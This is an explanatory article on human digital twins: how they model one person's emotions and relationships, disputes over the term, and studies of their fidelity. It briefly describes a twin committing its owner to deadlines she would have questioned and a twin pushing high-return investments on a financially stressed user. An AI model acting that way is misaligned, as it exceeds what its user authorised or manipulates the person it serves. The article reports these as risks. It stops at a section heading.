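# Human digital twins: the alignment risks of AI systems that model a specific person's emotions and relationships

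## What a human digital twin is

A human digital twin is a computer model of one particular person. It is built from that person's data, such as messages, recordings, medical records or interview answers, and used to predict what the person would do, simulate how they would react, or speak in their place. Some twins model a body or a single organ, while others model a mind, including how someone talks, what frightens them, whom they trust, and how they treat a partner or a colleague. The represented person is the person, living or dead, whom the twin models. The user is whoever talks to the twin or relies on its output, and the provider is the company or institution that builds or runs it. One individual can fill more than one of these roles, but many of the difficulties start when different people fill them.

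### From machines to minds

The idea of a digital twin comes from engineering. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, trace it to writing on computer simulation in the 1990s and to NASA, which in 2010 defined a digital twin as a highly realistic simulation that mirrors an air vehicle through its whole life. A twin in this sense needs a virtual model of a physical system and a continuous stream of data that keeps the model up to date. A car's dashboard display qualifies because the car's sensors keep updating it, but a static three-dimensional model of the same car does not, however precise its geometry. In a gearbox twin, sensors send in vibration readings, and software checks them for signs that a tooth will soon break. Engineers can then measure the twin's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the real gearbox, by seeing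 whether the tooth breaks.

Medicine adapted the digital twin to model a patient instead of a machine. *The role of digital twins in P4 medicine* discusses one early success, the artificial pancreas, whose model covers only a small part of the body's workings. Such a twin need not involve AI. *Enhancing randomized clinical trials with digital twins* describes how researchers can pair each trial participant with a computed twin and project the twin's disease forward under standard care, so that fewer patients have to take a placebo. These twins start from a participant's baseline measurements and the records of earlier patients. They don't require a live data stream, so medicine had already begun to relax that part of the engineers' definition.

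*Blocking the Reflection*, a review of AI in mental health, describes a more ambitious twin for psychiatry. It would reconstruct a person within their social surroundings, continuously take in every available measurement, and predict the course of an illness and the effects of treatment. The review suggests that large language models could help, but it also lists obstacles, from data quality to public trust, that must be overcome before patients could benefit.

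A large language model (LLM) is a system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and generate text. With one, a developer can imitate an individual from little more than that individual's writing. Researchers soon did this in bulk. Toubia, Guevara and colleagues (2025) built twins of the members of a representative US panel from rich data on each member, and compared people and twins across 19 preregistered studies. (The fidelity was poor: in the journal version, *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, the twins captured individual cognition only minimally better than a model with an empty profile.)

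Someone who receives a reply from a friend's digital twin, worded as the friend would word it, may well feel that the friend has answered, whereas no engineer, as Annoni and colleagues point out, mistakes the model of a turbine for the turbine.

### Cognitive digital twins and similar systems

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) defines a cognitive digital twin as a dynamic computational representation of one specific person's cognitive states, dispositions or processes. The twin is kept current with data about the person's behaviour, body or circumstances, and is used to model, predict or simulate that person's thinking, or to act as their proxy in communication or decisions.

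The definition has four components. A cognitive twin is person-specific, meaning that it purports to represent a particular individual, whereas an ordinary statistical model describes a population. It is typically dynamic, updating as the person's behaviour, relationships and goals change. It is cognitive, a word that Bonagiri and colleagues use broadly to cover emotion, memory, beliefs, communication style and even vulnerability to persuasion. And it has operational consequences, because someone acts on its output.

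They illustrate the last component with two invented people. Diego is a patient with depression and anxiety whose clinic trains a model on his therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use. He never talks to the model. His care team runs it to predict, for example, whether involving his family would help him keep taking his medication or break his trust. Maya is a designer who buys a twin of herself, which drafts her replies and attends minor meetings. It also commits her to deadlines she would have questioned.

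Plenty of software stores facts about its users without being a twin. The table condenses the comparison that Bonagiri and colleagues draw.

| System | What it usually models | What brings it closer to a cognitive twin |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender or advertising profile | Tastes, likely clicks and purchases | Claims about attention, emotion, belief or judgement that reach across domains |
| Digital phenotyping (inferring mental health from phones and wearables) | Behavioural signs of risk | Use of one person's signals to simulate, classify or intervene |
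| Companion chatbot | A conversation and a relationship | A long-term model of the user's mind that shapes decisions or self-knowledge |
| Assistant with memory | Tasks and the user's instructions | Actions that rest on a model of how the user thinks or communicates |
| Medical twin of an organ | Physiology and treatment | A model of cognition as well as of the body |

Companion chatbots are the most likely source of confusion. Their visible characters are usually invented rather than based on real people. If the system models a specific person, that person is the user. Findings about attachment to companion characters therefore only partly apply to a twin of somebody's mother or ex-husband.

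The category has no sharp boundary. A clinic may run a single simulation from old records, or a company may train an avatar on a dead man's fixed archive. Bonagiri and colleagues call these static snapshots. An institution with too little data on Diego may use data on "patients like Diego" instead. None of these is a full cognitive twin, but each is relevant once people treat its output as evidence about one person's mind.

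### Whom the twin models, and who uses it

The simplest human digital twin is a twin of oneself. Sentience, which launched on 26 March 2026, builds a chatbot from its customer's emails, Slack messages, notes and social media. Its founder, Sam Kececi, calls it "the digital version of you, but with perfect memory". He let a reporter interview his twin before the reporter met him. The reporter's Fast Company article, *I met my AI twin—and now I'm in an existential crisis*, describes a week of testing in which the program mimicked the reporter's writing quirks almost uncannily.

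A digital twin's users can change while the person it represents stays the same. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained a system on his interviews, public writing and internal communications to help him draft. He then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), so they could consult it in place of him.

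People usually build a twin of another living person from their own records of that person. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program that turns a co-worker's chat logs, emails and documents into a "skill", a folder of written instructions that an AI agent can load. One file describes the colleague's working methods and another describes their manner. If the output sounds wrong, the user types a correction such as "he would not say that", and the program revises the files. The program also has settings for celebrities and personal relationships. On 28 May 2026 its public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. Jiang, in *Colleague Skill*, reported that the project had gone viral among young Chinese workers already uneasy about their jobs. A related project, *Ex-Partner.skill*, takes chat logs, photos and social media posts from a past relationship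 and generates a skill that talks like the former partner. Its developers say it is for reflection and healing only and forbid its use for stalking. The process they describe does not involve the former partner.

Griefbots are chatbots or avatars that imitate someone who has died. HereAfter AI, StoryFile and You, Only Virtual sell griefbots that combine conversational AI with recordings and other archives. The users are often, but not always, relatives. *When workers become ‘skills’* (Qian and Yu, 2026) recounts that a "Zhang Xuefeng.skill" appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub shortly after the death of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese university admissions consultant. Its creator claimed to have distilled Zhang's way of thinking and speaking from his books and interviews. No griefbot meets the engineers' test of a live connection, because a dead person produces no new data.

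In the remaining arrangement, an institution models someone and uses the model itself. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) briefly describes A-CONECT, a dementia project that trains a twin on each participant's conversations and then tests conversational strategies on the twins at scale. At Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, the researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad is working towards a pilot of "AI surrogates", which would estimate what a patient who can no longer speak would have wanted. No hospital had deployed one when Ars Technica interviewed him for *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*. The proposal has some early support from a proof-of-principle study, cited in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, in which machine learning on common personal data predicted hypothetical treatment preferences more accurately than most human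 surrogates did.

### The dispute over the word "twin"

Annoni and colleagues think that nobody should call these systems twins. The word implies two separate things that strongly resemble each other. They identify three respects in which a language model might resemble a person strongly enough, each more demanding than the last.

On the behaviourist reading, a model counts as a twin if its outputs sound like the person. It would pass a test if people who know the person well could not tell its messages from real ones. In a similar test, researchers put ten philosophical questions to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and to a model trained further on his writings, collecting four unedited answers from the model to each question. Experts on Dennett and readers of a philosophy blog could largely pick out his answers. Annoni and colleagues attribute the model's failure to gaps in personal data,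 the tendency of LLMs to produce confident falsehoods, and the fact that people change while a trained model stays the same.

The representational reading is more demanding. It requires the twin to have access to the memories and experiences that made the person who they are, and to act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. A model trained only on the philosopher Derek Parfit's books would have no information about his passion for photography. It might correctly predict that he liked taking pictures, but only because many people like him did. Any archive records only a small part of a life, and developers can at best run separate configurations for separate roles behind a single interface. The phenomenal reading requires the twin to have experiences like the person's. Annoni and colleagues regard current LLMs as almost certainly not conscious, so they rule this reading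 out.

Of these arguments, the representational objection holds up best, because making a model faster or more fluent does not supply the parts of a person's life that it lacks. The behaviourist verdict relies on one 2024 experiment with one philosopher and a model that is now old, so a repeat could come out differently. The point about frozen models is weaker for systems that look up a person's documents each time they answer, because the provider can add new documents without retraining. The phenomenal bar seems too high for the word "twin", since engineers call a jet engine's digital model a twin even though it burns no fuel.

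Researchers have struggled to find a better name. Annoni and colleagues discuss "role-playing system", which compares the model to an actor, and "linguistic pattern engine", but endorse neither. They reject "AI SIM", short for AI simulation of an individual mind, which Voinea, Porsdam Mann and Earp proposed for nearly the opposite reason. Those three thought "twin" understated the likeness, because a twin is a different individual and these systems aim to simulate the person themselves. *From AI SIM to AI twinning* (2026) would place systems on a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* uses "digital doppelgänger" for a program that mimics someone's personality, decisions and recall, while Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues prefer "duplicate" in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*. Jurcys,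 Greenwald and colleagues keep "twin" in *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (2026) and describe it as an intimate extension of the individual.

The choice of term seems to make little difference to the risks. Bonagiri and colleagues, who were not responding to Annoni, hold that rules should apply whenever a system makes claims about a specific person's mind and someone acts on them, whatever the vendor calls it. If Diego says that involving his family would do harm, and his therapist instead follows the model's prediction that it wouldn't, calling the software a care planner does not protect him. The colleague project supports this view. Zhou and colleagues disclaim any faithful simulation of a person and describe their output as an editable artifact, yet they still list emotional overattachment and non-consensual simulation among the risks of the project's relationship setting.

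Names may still affect how much people initially trust a system. Annoni and colleagues' evidence comes from an experiment on crime policy, in which people who read of crime as a "virus" leaned towards social reform and people who read of it as a "predator" leaned towards enforcement. They call for studies of how users respond to the various labels for personalised LLMs. Bonagiri and colleagues' functional test is more useful for deciding which systems need scrutiny, because a vendor can't avoid it by renaming the product.

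### What alignment means here

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour serves the intentions and interests it is supposed to serve. It is different from competence. A video recommender that maximises viewing time may do exactly what its owner asked, and do it well, while keeping viewers up later than they would like. It is then aligned with the owner's target but badly aligned with the viewers. Any claim that a system is aligned therefore needs to specify whom it is aligned with and which of their wishes it serves.

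It is reasonable to start by aligning an ordinary assistant with the person giving it instructions. A twin of a specific person also involves the person it models, who may be absent, unaware or dead, and whose interests may conflict with those of the user and the provider. A user may draw comfort from a model of an ex-partner whether or not the ex-partner would have agreed to it.

Even when a twin represents its own user, an accurate imitation can fail to serve that person's interests. Maya was under time pressure and answering to superiors when she wrote the emails her twin is based on. A twin that copied them perfectly would also copy her deference, including the concessions she regrets. Bonagiri and colleagues make the same distinction between imitating her style and knowing what she would endorse on reflection. A precise model of what makes a person give in may also be more dangerous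 than a crude one if whoever holds it has a reason to manipulate them.

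## How a model of one person's feelings and relationships is built

Most conversational twins follow the same cycle. Software collects data about a person, extracts traits and memories from it, estimates the person's current feelings, and works out how they relate to whoever is talking to the twin. It then writes a reply and revises the model. Every step loses information that later steps usually can't recover.

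Two research systems have been described in enough detail to follow the whole cycle. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz et al., 2025) describes a twin that chats in a person's place and runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai et al., 2026) presents AI YOU, which infers a user's personality from conversation and passes the result to that user's twin in a virtual town, where twins are meant to make friends and take on work. Coll and colleagues demonstrated their system on an invented man, and Lin and colleagues tested theirs on existing datasets and fictional roles. Both papers are therefore better evidence of how twins are designed than of how well a twin of a real person would perform.

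### Collecting the data

The Digital Me keeps slow-changing facts about a person separate from daily events. The facts cover interests, education, habits, goals, major life events and social contacts, and come from CVs, questionnaires, conversations and self-reports. Daily events come from chat logs, which record who took part and when, and from a Garmin wristband, which supplies heart rate, stress level, sleep and activity. To avoid overloading the model, the software stores the raw readings only temporarily and sends the model periodic summaries and large deviations.

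AI YOU relies mainly on text. Users can fill in their own profile or let the system infer one from their conversations and behaviour. Letting the system infer the profile saves effort, but it can leave users with a profile they have never read.

A chat log contains only what people chose to type. If a couple argue by text and make up in the kitchen, a twin that learns from the log will have no evidence of the reconciliation. Voice and video could fill part of this gap. In *Human digital twin for long-distance relationships*, Li, Kocaballi and Garcia (2025) propose adding tone of voice, brief facial expressions, heart-rate variability, sleep and stress markers, but they report no results for any of them.

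People may also refuse to share personal data. In *Supporting Couples' Social Well-being in Daily Life*, Naito, Bickmore and colleagues (2026) interviewed five couples about technology that would monitor their conversations and help them get along. One man was uncomfortable sharing his personal life or emotions, while another said that companies already had so much of his data that he didn't much care. Several participants wanted to choose which kinds of data to share.

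### Extracting traits and memories

AI YOU condenses a person into 22 fields. Five are demographic, such as age and occupation. Five hold the Big Five, psychology's most widely used set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Eight record fear of rejection, avoidance of depending on people, belief in one's own abilities, loneliness, positive mood, negative mood, communication style and relationship goals. The last four hold the Myers–Briggs personality type, which Lin and colleagues include because users recognise it, though they acknowledge that its validity is disputed.

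An LLM reads the conversation and returns a value for each field, with a confidence between 0 and 1. It is instructed to return "null", an empty value, when there is too little evidence. For example, if someone has only asked about train times, the field for fear of rejection should stay blank. The system also compares an estimate from the full recent conversation with one from a minimal excerpt and gives less weight to traits with weak support.

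AI YOU then combines the new reading with what it already holds. It stores each numerical trait as a mean and a variance, where a larger variance means a less certain estimate. Each new observation gets a variance of 1 minus the LLM's confidence, with a floor of 0.001. The system averages old and new, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

new mean = (old mean ÷ old variance + observation ÷ its variance) ÷ (1 ÷ old variance + 1 ÷ observation's variance)

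Suppose the stored score for extraversion is 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, and a lively conversation suggests 0.9. If the LLM's confidence is 0.2, the score rises to about 0.60. At a confidence of 0.75 it rises to 0.70, and at full confidence it rises to 0.90, almost entirely replacing the earlier estimate. Under this formula, a single reading at full confidence carries as much weight as 500 readings at a confidence of 0.5. How cautiously the method updates a score therefore depends on the LLM's own confidence scores. Even a reading at zero confidence would move the score to 0.58, so the empty outputs are necessary.

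For some traits, the system reports a set of plausible ranges instead of a single value. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sizes these sets based on past errors so that they contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. In Lin and colleagues' personality tests, the sets contained the right answer between 92.1% and 97.6% of the time.

With GPT-5.4, AI YOU's estimates were only slightly more accurate than those from simply asking the model for scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error fell from 0.268 to 0.265 for social media posts and from 0.451 to 0.438 for personal essays. The essay labels were all either 0 or 1, so answering 0.5 every time would have given an average error of 0.5. Calibration, or how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy, improved more. The mismatch fell from 0.109 to 0.071 for the posts and from 0.326 to 0.214 for the essays.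 Lin and colleagues ran no such test on fear of rejection, loneliness or relationship goals, which are probably the fields that matter most in a model of someone's relationships.

Memories are condensed in a similar way. AI YOU keeps up to 20 recent turns of conversation word for word. Every ten turns it compresses the oldest block into a summary of events and emotional trends, and it later searches the summaries for lasting patterns. The Digital Me has GPT-4o write a reflection after each dialogue on its emotional tone and the motives behind it. Summaries lose the original wording, so an affectionate insult can become "expressed hostility". AI YOU partly addresses this by linking each summary to the original dialogue, so a periodic check can find and repair inconsistencies.

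### Inferring the current emotion

The Digital Me passes messages through an emotion classifier, a small model that labels text by the feeling it expresses, and adds hourly and daily summaries of the wristband data. AI YOU's "affective monitor" uses the current message and recent history to estimate the user's emotion, its intensity and where it is heading. Intensity helps the system choose a response, because mild and severe distress may have the same label but need different handling.

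In a test on 564 lines of everyday dialogue, the monitor labeled each line with one of six emotions or "no emotion". Running on GPT-5.4, it matched the dataset's label 66.3% of the time with the preceding conversation and 60.8% without it. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removing the conversation lowered agreement more, from 62.9% to 55.5%. The system had no long personal history for any of the speakers, so the test does not show how much one would help.

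Sensors raise a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A raised heart rate can mean fear, anger or physical exertion. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a study of smartwatch users, quotes one whose Garmin reported "100% stressed" during a bike ride home. Many participants ignored such mismatches because they trusted their own feelings, but some became unsure of how they felt and trusted the algorithm more. A twin that takes these readings as input has no feelings of its own to check them against, and a filter that passes on large deviations, like the Digital Me's, could easily pass on a false stress reading caused by exercise.

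LLMs can also overreact to emotional text. In an experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people and their survey-answering twins wrote about feeling grateful or lacking control, which shifted the twins' stated feelings more than the people's. If the same holds for conversational twins, a prompt noting that someone had a bad day could make the twin sound far more upset than the person is.

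A small invented example shows how a system might handle weak emotional evidence. Ben is angry with his partner Ana on one evening in five, so before she hears from him the chance that he is angry is 0.2. When he is angry, the chance that he sends a curt reply is 0.6. When he isn't, it is 0.3, because he may be tired or cooking. Tonight his reply is curt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

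P(angry | curt) = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.33

The curt reply has raised the chance of anger from 20% to 33%, but Ben is still twice as likely not to be angry.

Now suppose that the system stores "Ben is angry" as a fact, which amounts to giving it a probability of 1. Ten minutes later Ben sends a warm message, the kind he would send with probability 0.1 if he were angry and 0.4 if he were not. If the system had kept its estimate of 0.33, the message would lower it to 0.11. But under Bayes' rule a probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever evidence arrives, so the system would go on treating Ben as angry.

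The errors build up over time. Suppose that in 100 evenings Ben is angry on 20 and sends a curt reply on 36, but is angry on only 12 of those 36. A system that records anger after every curt reply will make 36 entries, 24 of them false. If it later uses 36% as Ben's base rate of anger, it will put the probability that he is angry at 0.53 after the next curt reply. Although Ben hasn't changed, the system will now classify him as probably angry on the same evidence that used to lead it to classify him as probably not angry.

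The numbers also differ between couples. If Ben were curt on 55% of the evenings when he wasn't angry, a curt reply would raise the chance that he was angry only from 0.20 to 0.21. One of the women Naito and colleagues interviewed expected an AI to misread her relationship in this way: "you guys sound so rude to each other".

### Representing relationships

The Digital Me gives each of the person's contacts an entry with their name, their relationship to the person, their interests and how they tend to converse. This lets the twin greet a friend differently from a manager. But the entry describes the contact only as the person sees them. If the person has quarrelled with their sister, for example, her entry may reflect the quarrel more than what she is like.

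AI YOU has a relationship monitor that tracks the sentiment between people, the state of their interaction and how their relationship might develop. It treats uncertain interpretations as hypotheses until repeated evidence supports them. This would stop the system from concluding from one curt reply that someone is angry, but it might not help after many curt replies, because an ambiguous signal stays ambiguous however often it recurs.

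A separate risk monitor checks for manipulation, romance scams and unsafe emotional dependence. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user is under financial stress and their twin recommends high-return investments. The monitors should classify the user as anxious, the relationship as "asymmetric persuasion" and the risk as high. The system can then issue a warning or restrict personalisation.

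How well a system reads relationships depends heavily on its underlying LLM. Lin and colleagues had several models decide whether a described exchange was a conflict. Qwen-3.6-Max was right 90.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 71.6%, although about 6% of GPT-5.4's answers came back in an unusable format. Two smaller OLMo models scored 50% to 53%, where random guessing would score about 50%, but at least some of their samples were smaller.

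A couple has properties that neither partner's profile contains. Li and colleagues propose modelling a long-distance couple on two levels. The individual level would cover each partner's emotions, routines and preferred ways of communicating. The dyadic level, which describes the pair, would cover how often and how well they talk, when their free hours overlap across time zones, what goals they share, and how their cultural backgrounds affect how they understand each other.

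Li and colleagues also describe routes a message could take between two people and their twins. One partner could record an experience through their own twin, which would add emotional context, and the other would receive it after waking up. The two twins could build a shared virtual space for both partners. One partner could also plan an event with the other's twin while the other is offline. Each twin adds an interpretation that the sender may never see, so a twin's misreading of one partner can become part of what the other receives.

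All of this remains a proposal. Li and colleagues searched four academic databases for work published between January 2014 and November 2024 and found no study that applied digital twins to long-distance relationships.

The interviews by Naito and colleagues suggest one way to collect data on a pair. Each partner rated themselves and the other on the same questions about listening, understanding and awareness. The researchers then asked about the area where the ratings differed most. One couple's ratings differed most on awareness. The man sometimes had no energy to spend time with his partner and wished she would notice. The couple then designed a messaging assistant that detects the start of a conflict and prompts each partner to consider the other's perspective.

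The participants were mostly happy for a system to mediate but resisted advice from an AI. Naito and colleagues recommend that such systems adapt to each couple and obtain consent from both partners, since a conversation is data about two people. They also note that other researchers have gone further and built agents that represent each partner and negotiate with each other. The study included only five couples, mostly young and apparently satisfied with their relationships, so it can't establish what couples in general want. But it does reveal a weakness in modeling a couple by joining two individual twins, because neither twin would include the difference between how a person sees himself and how his partner sees him.

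### Generating a reply

Developers have three main ways to make an LLM speak as a particular person, and often combine them. The simplest is to put a written profile or an interview transcript in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The second is retrieval, in which software searches a store of memories and selects a few for each reply. The third is to train the model further on the person's words.

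| Method | Data needed | Typical failures | How to update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile or interview in the prompt | A description, questionnaire or transcript short enough to fit | Invents what the profile leaves out; drifts out of character in long conversations | Edit the text |
| Retrieval from memories | A dated archive that shows who said what to whom | Misses a relevant memory or returns an outdated one | Add, correct or delete entries |
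| Further training | A large body of the person's own text or speech | Lacks recent events; high cost for each person; may weaken the model's general abilities | Train again |

Prompting is the most common method because it works immediately, without training. The colleague "skills" described earlier use this method. According to Lin and colleagues' review of earlier research, personas set only by a prompt affect both personality test results and writing style, but they tend to fade during a conversation, and larger models may be less stable than smaller ones. Interviews give the model far more information about a person than a list of traits does. The review cites a 2024 study in which models given interview transcripts predicted people's survey answers well, though this result applies to surveys, not intimate conversation.

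Further training can take a lot of material. Coll and colleagues mention a social media influencer with more than 1.8 million followers who in 2023 trained a model on 2,000 hours of her content and charged fans by the minute to talk to it. Few private individuals have recorded that much, and a model trained on public content would learn how someone addresses an audience, which may be nothing like how they talk to a spouse. Training can also make a model more consistent. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired outputs, cut inconsistency by more than 55%, but required expensive training for each persona.

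The Digital Me combines a profile with retrieval. Coll and colleagues speak of "training" it, but the process changes only what goes into the prompt, not GPT-4o itself. The software scores each memory for importance, recency and relevance to the current message. Relevance depends on how close the memory is in meaning to the message, with extra weight for keywords. GPT-4o rates importance from 0 to 10. Its ratings of 22 sample memories fell within the normal spread of those from 73 people who had read the same background and tried to put themselves in the man's place. The ratings are therefore plausible to outsiders, but this comparison doesn't establish what a real person would count as important in their own life.

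Recency combines the time since the memory was created, *a*, with the time since the system last retrieved it, *b*:

recency = 0.4 × 0.9^*a* + 0.6 × 0.6^*b*

A memory that is ten time units old and last came up one unit ago scores 0.50. The same memory would score 0.14 if it had never come up since it was created. Coll and colleagues chose the constants by trial and error to imitate the way recall strengthens human memory. As a side effect, the user influences which memories remain prominent. A widow who keeps asking her husband's digital twin about their last argument would make that argument more likely to come up again.

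The software puts the ten best matches from the profile and the 25 best from the daily memories into a prompt, along with the current conversation and the contact's details. GPT-4o drafts a reply and is told not to add details it wasn't given. A second pass adjusts the style, using up to 50 earlier dialogues between the person and this contact. If there are none, it uses the person's 50 latest messages to other people, so a new acquaintance may get a reply in the tone the person uses with close friends.

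For the demonstration, Coll and colleagues invented Martin, a 29-year-old technology enthusiast, and wrote five days of chat between him and his friend Peter. They then compared the twin with a plain GPT-4o given only a description of Martin. The plain model replied that football was going well, although Martin had told Peter he was losing interest in it. The twin correctly mentioned his switch to the gym. It also retrieved the "logic bugs" in his AI project but not the project's purpose, a typical retrieval failure.

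The twin also lost Martin's pushiness. In the original chats, Martin badgered Peter to watch a television series and was disappointed when Peter didn't. Both versions of the twin took the same news calmly and told Peter to go at his own pace. They reproduced Martin's slang and emojis much better than his behaviour when disappointed. Coll and colleagues suspect that safety policies push LLMs towards agreeable answers. Someone who rehearsed a difficult conversation with such a twin would probably find it easier than the real one.

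### Updating the model

A twin has to change as the person changes but stay in character during a conversation. To keep the twin in character, AI YOU uses a "memory anchor", a running note of the person's identity, speaking style, values, boundaries and recent commitments. Every ten turns, a separate process rewrites the note to include what has just happened.

Lin and colleagues tested the anchor on eight fictional roles over conversations of 100 turns. An LLM judge rated the refreshed personas 4.48 out of 5 for fidelity, compared with 3.61 for personas with a fixed prompt. In a second test, seven agents played Werewolf, a party game in which players accuse and try to persuade one another. Refreshing the note reduced personality drift in three of the four models, but Gemini-2.5-Flash did slightly worse with it. Both tests measure whether a character stays consistent, so they don't show whether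 a twin represents a real person accurately.

Long-term change is harder to model. AI YOU's published formula makes a stored trait more certain with every new observation, and never less certain as time passes. Suppose the extraversion score from before receives 50 more readings at a confidence of 0.5. If the person then withdraws socially after a bereavement, the next reading at that confidence will move the score only about 2% of the way to its new value. Getting halfway would take roughly 50 more readings. The formula suits a stable trait that the system measures better over time, but it would fit more people if older evidence gradually lost weight.

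A system can also mistake a twin's own output for evidence about the person. Lin and colleagues describe a loop in which simulated interactions produce new evidence about behaviour, which is used to update the profile and improve later simulations. If that evidence includes the twin's own conversations, the loop can reinforce the twin's mistakes. For example, a twin that wrongly treats Ben as irritable will write irritable messages, and the system may then count those messages as further evidence that he is irritable. If developers labelled each piece of evidence by who produced it, they could keep the twin's output out of the profile.

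The person being modeled could catch many of these errors if they can see the model. Lin and colleagues say any real deployment would need explicit consent and ways for users to inspect, correct and delete what the system has inferred about them. They have not yet studied how people use such controls over time.

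## How closely twins match the people they represent

Researchers usually test a twin by asking it and the person it models the same questions, then comparing the answers. Almost all the evidence comes from twins of real people that answer surveys by choosing options on a form. Nobody in these studies confided in the twins or argued with them, so the results apply only partly to a twin that talks like someone's husband or daughter.

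### Three ways to measure fidelity

The simplest measure is raw agreement. When a question has fixed options, researchers count how often the twin picks the person's answer. On a numerical scale, they usually give credit for near misses by dividing the average gap between the two answers by the scale's range and subtracting the result from 1. If Ana rates her loneliness at 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 5, the gap is 2, the range is 6, and the accuracy is 0.67.

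A system can agree with a person's reported emotions most of the time and still miss an emotion entirely. Ben, in the earlier example, is angry on one evening in five. A system that answered "not angry" every evening would be right 80% of the time but would never detect his anger.

Correlation across people measures, for a single question, whether people with higher scores have twins with higher scores. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Suppose Ana rates her loneliness at 4 and Ben rates his at 6. If both twins answer 5, each is off by one point, and their answers don't show who is lonelier. If the twins answer 5 and 7, each is still off by one point, but Ben's twin now correctly gives the higher score, so the correlation improves while the accuracy stays the same.

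Normalised accuracy adjusts for people's inconsistency. Researchers ask each person the same questions twice, some weeks apart, and divide the twin's agreement with the person by the person's agreement with their own earlier answers. If a twin matches 68% of Ana's answers and Ana repeats 80% of her own earlier answers, the twin's score is 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85, even though it gets 32% of her answers wrong. If random guessing would match 27% of her answers, it would score 0.34.

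### The interview agents and the mega-study

The first high score, which is also the best known, came from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans and had an AI interviewer talk to each of them for about two hours about their childhood, family, work and views on society. They then gave an LLM each transcript and told it to imitate that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour, these agents matched 68.85% of the participants' answers. Participants matched 81.25% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later, and relative to that consistency the agents' normalised accuracy was 0.85. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, so the interviews added 0.14.

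*Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, the set of 19 studies mentioned at the start, was a harder test. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Science Advances* in September 2026, with the same headline figures. Its 23 co-authors contributed questions from their own fields, including privacy, politics, hiring, luxury goods and storytelling. They built each twin by giving GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, including those from 19 personality tests and a set of cognitive tests. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of these people took part in new studies, and their twins answered the same questions. The researchers compared the people's answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article. Some of the material had never been published, which made it less likely that the model had been trained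 on the results.

| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (GPT-4.1 with an empty profile) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full profile raised accuracy by 0.014 over an empty one, and its lead over the demographic profile was too small to distinguish from chance. It helped more with telling people apart. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represent was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins captured some individual differences. But the average correlation was weak, at about 0.20, which is similar to the correlation between height and intelligence. At that level, the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

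The researchers also tried GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the panel's data, but the original GPT-4.1, with its randomness setting at zero, gave the highest correlation, 0.232. The data seem to be part of the limit, because a conventional machine-learning model, trained separately for each outcome on as many as 650 people's real answers, stayed below 0.29. The twins had seen no answers to the new questions, yet they did as well as that model did when trained on about 180 people's answers. This is useful to a researcher planning a survey, who would have fewer answers to collect, but it is little help to someone who wants to know what one person thinks.

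### The five distortions

The researchers then looked for patterns in the errors. They had registered the outcomes and the use of correlation in advance, but not this analysis, so the five distortions are exploratory findings.

The twins were too similar to one another, which the researchers call insufficient individuation. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Although the full twins were given hundreds of their person's answers, their responses were on average closer to those of the empty-profile model (a gap of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own (0.252).

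When the twins' answers differed from the generic model's, they relied on stereotypes. A full twin differed from a twin with only demographic facts by just 0.132. A twin of a 60-year-old churchgoing conservative tended to give answers close to the model's stereotype of such people, even when it had that person's own personality scores.

Accuracy also differed between groups, a distortion known as representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance, probably because the LLM's training text contains more writing by and about them.

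The twins also had ideological biases of their own. They were more likely than their human counterparts to agree that people are fair and can be trusted, and they expressed more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. Their responses were also more favorable to technology, with greater acceptance of hiring by algorithm and lower ratings of how intrusive online ad targeting is. When they rated the creativity of ideas, they gave ideas lower scores for coming from humans.

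Hyper-rationality is the last of the five. Twins tended to answer factual questions correctly when the people they represented got them wrong, and they failed to reproduce some well-known irrational habits. For example, people tend to stay with the default option. The twins showed no such effect in an unpublished experiment but a strong one in a famous published experiment, probably because the model's training data described the published one. A twin can therefore reproduce a human bias on a classic test but not on a new one.

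### Why one study reports 0.85 and the other 0.20

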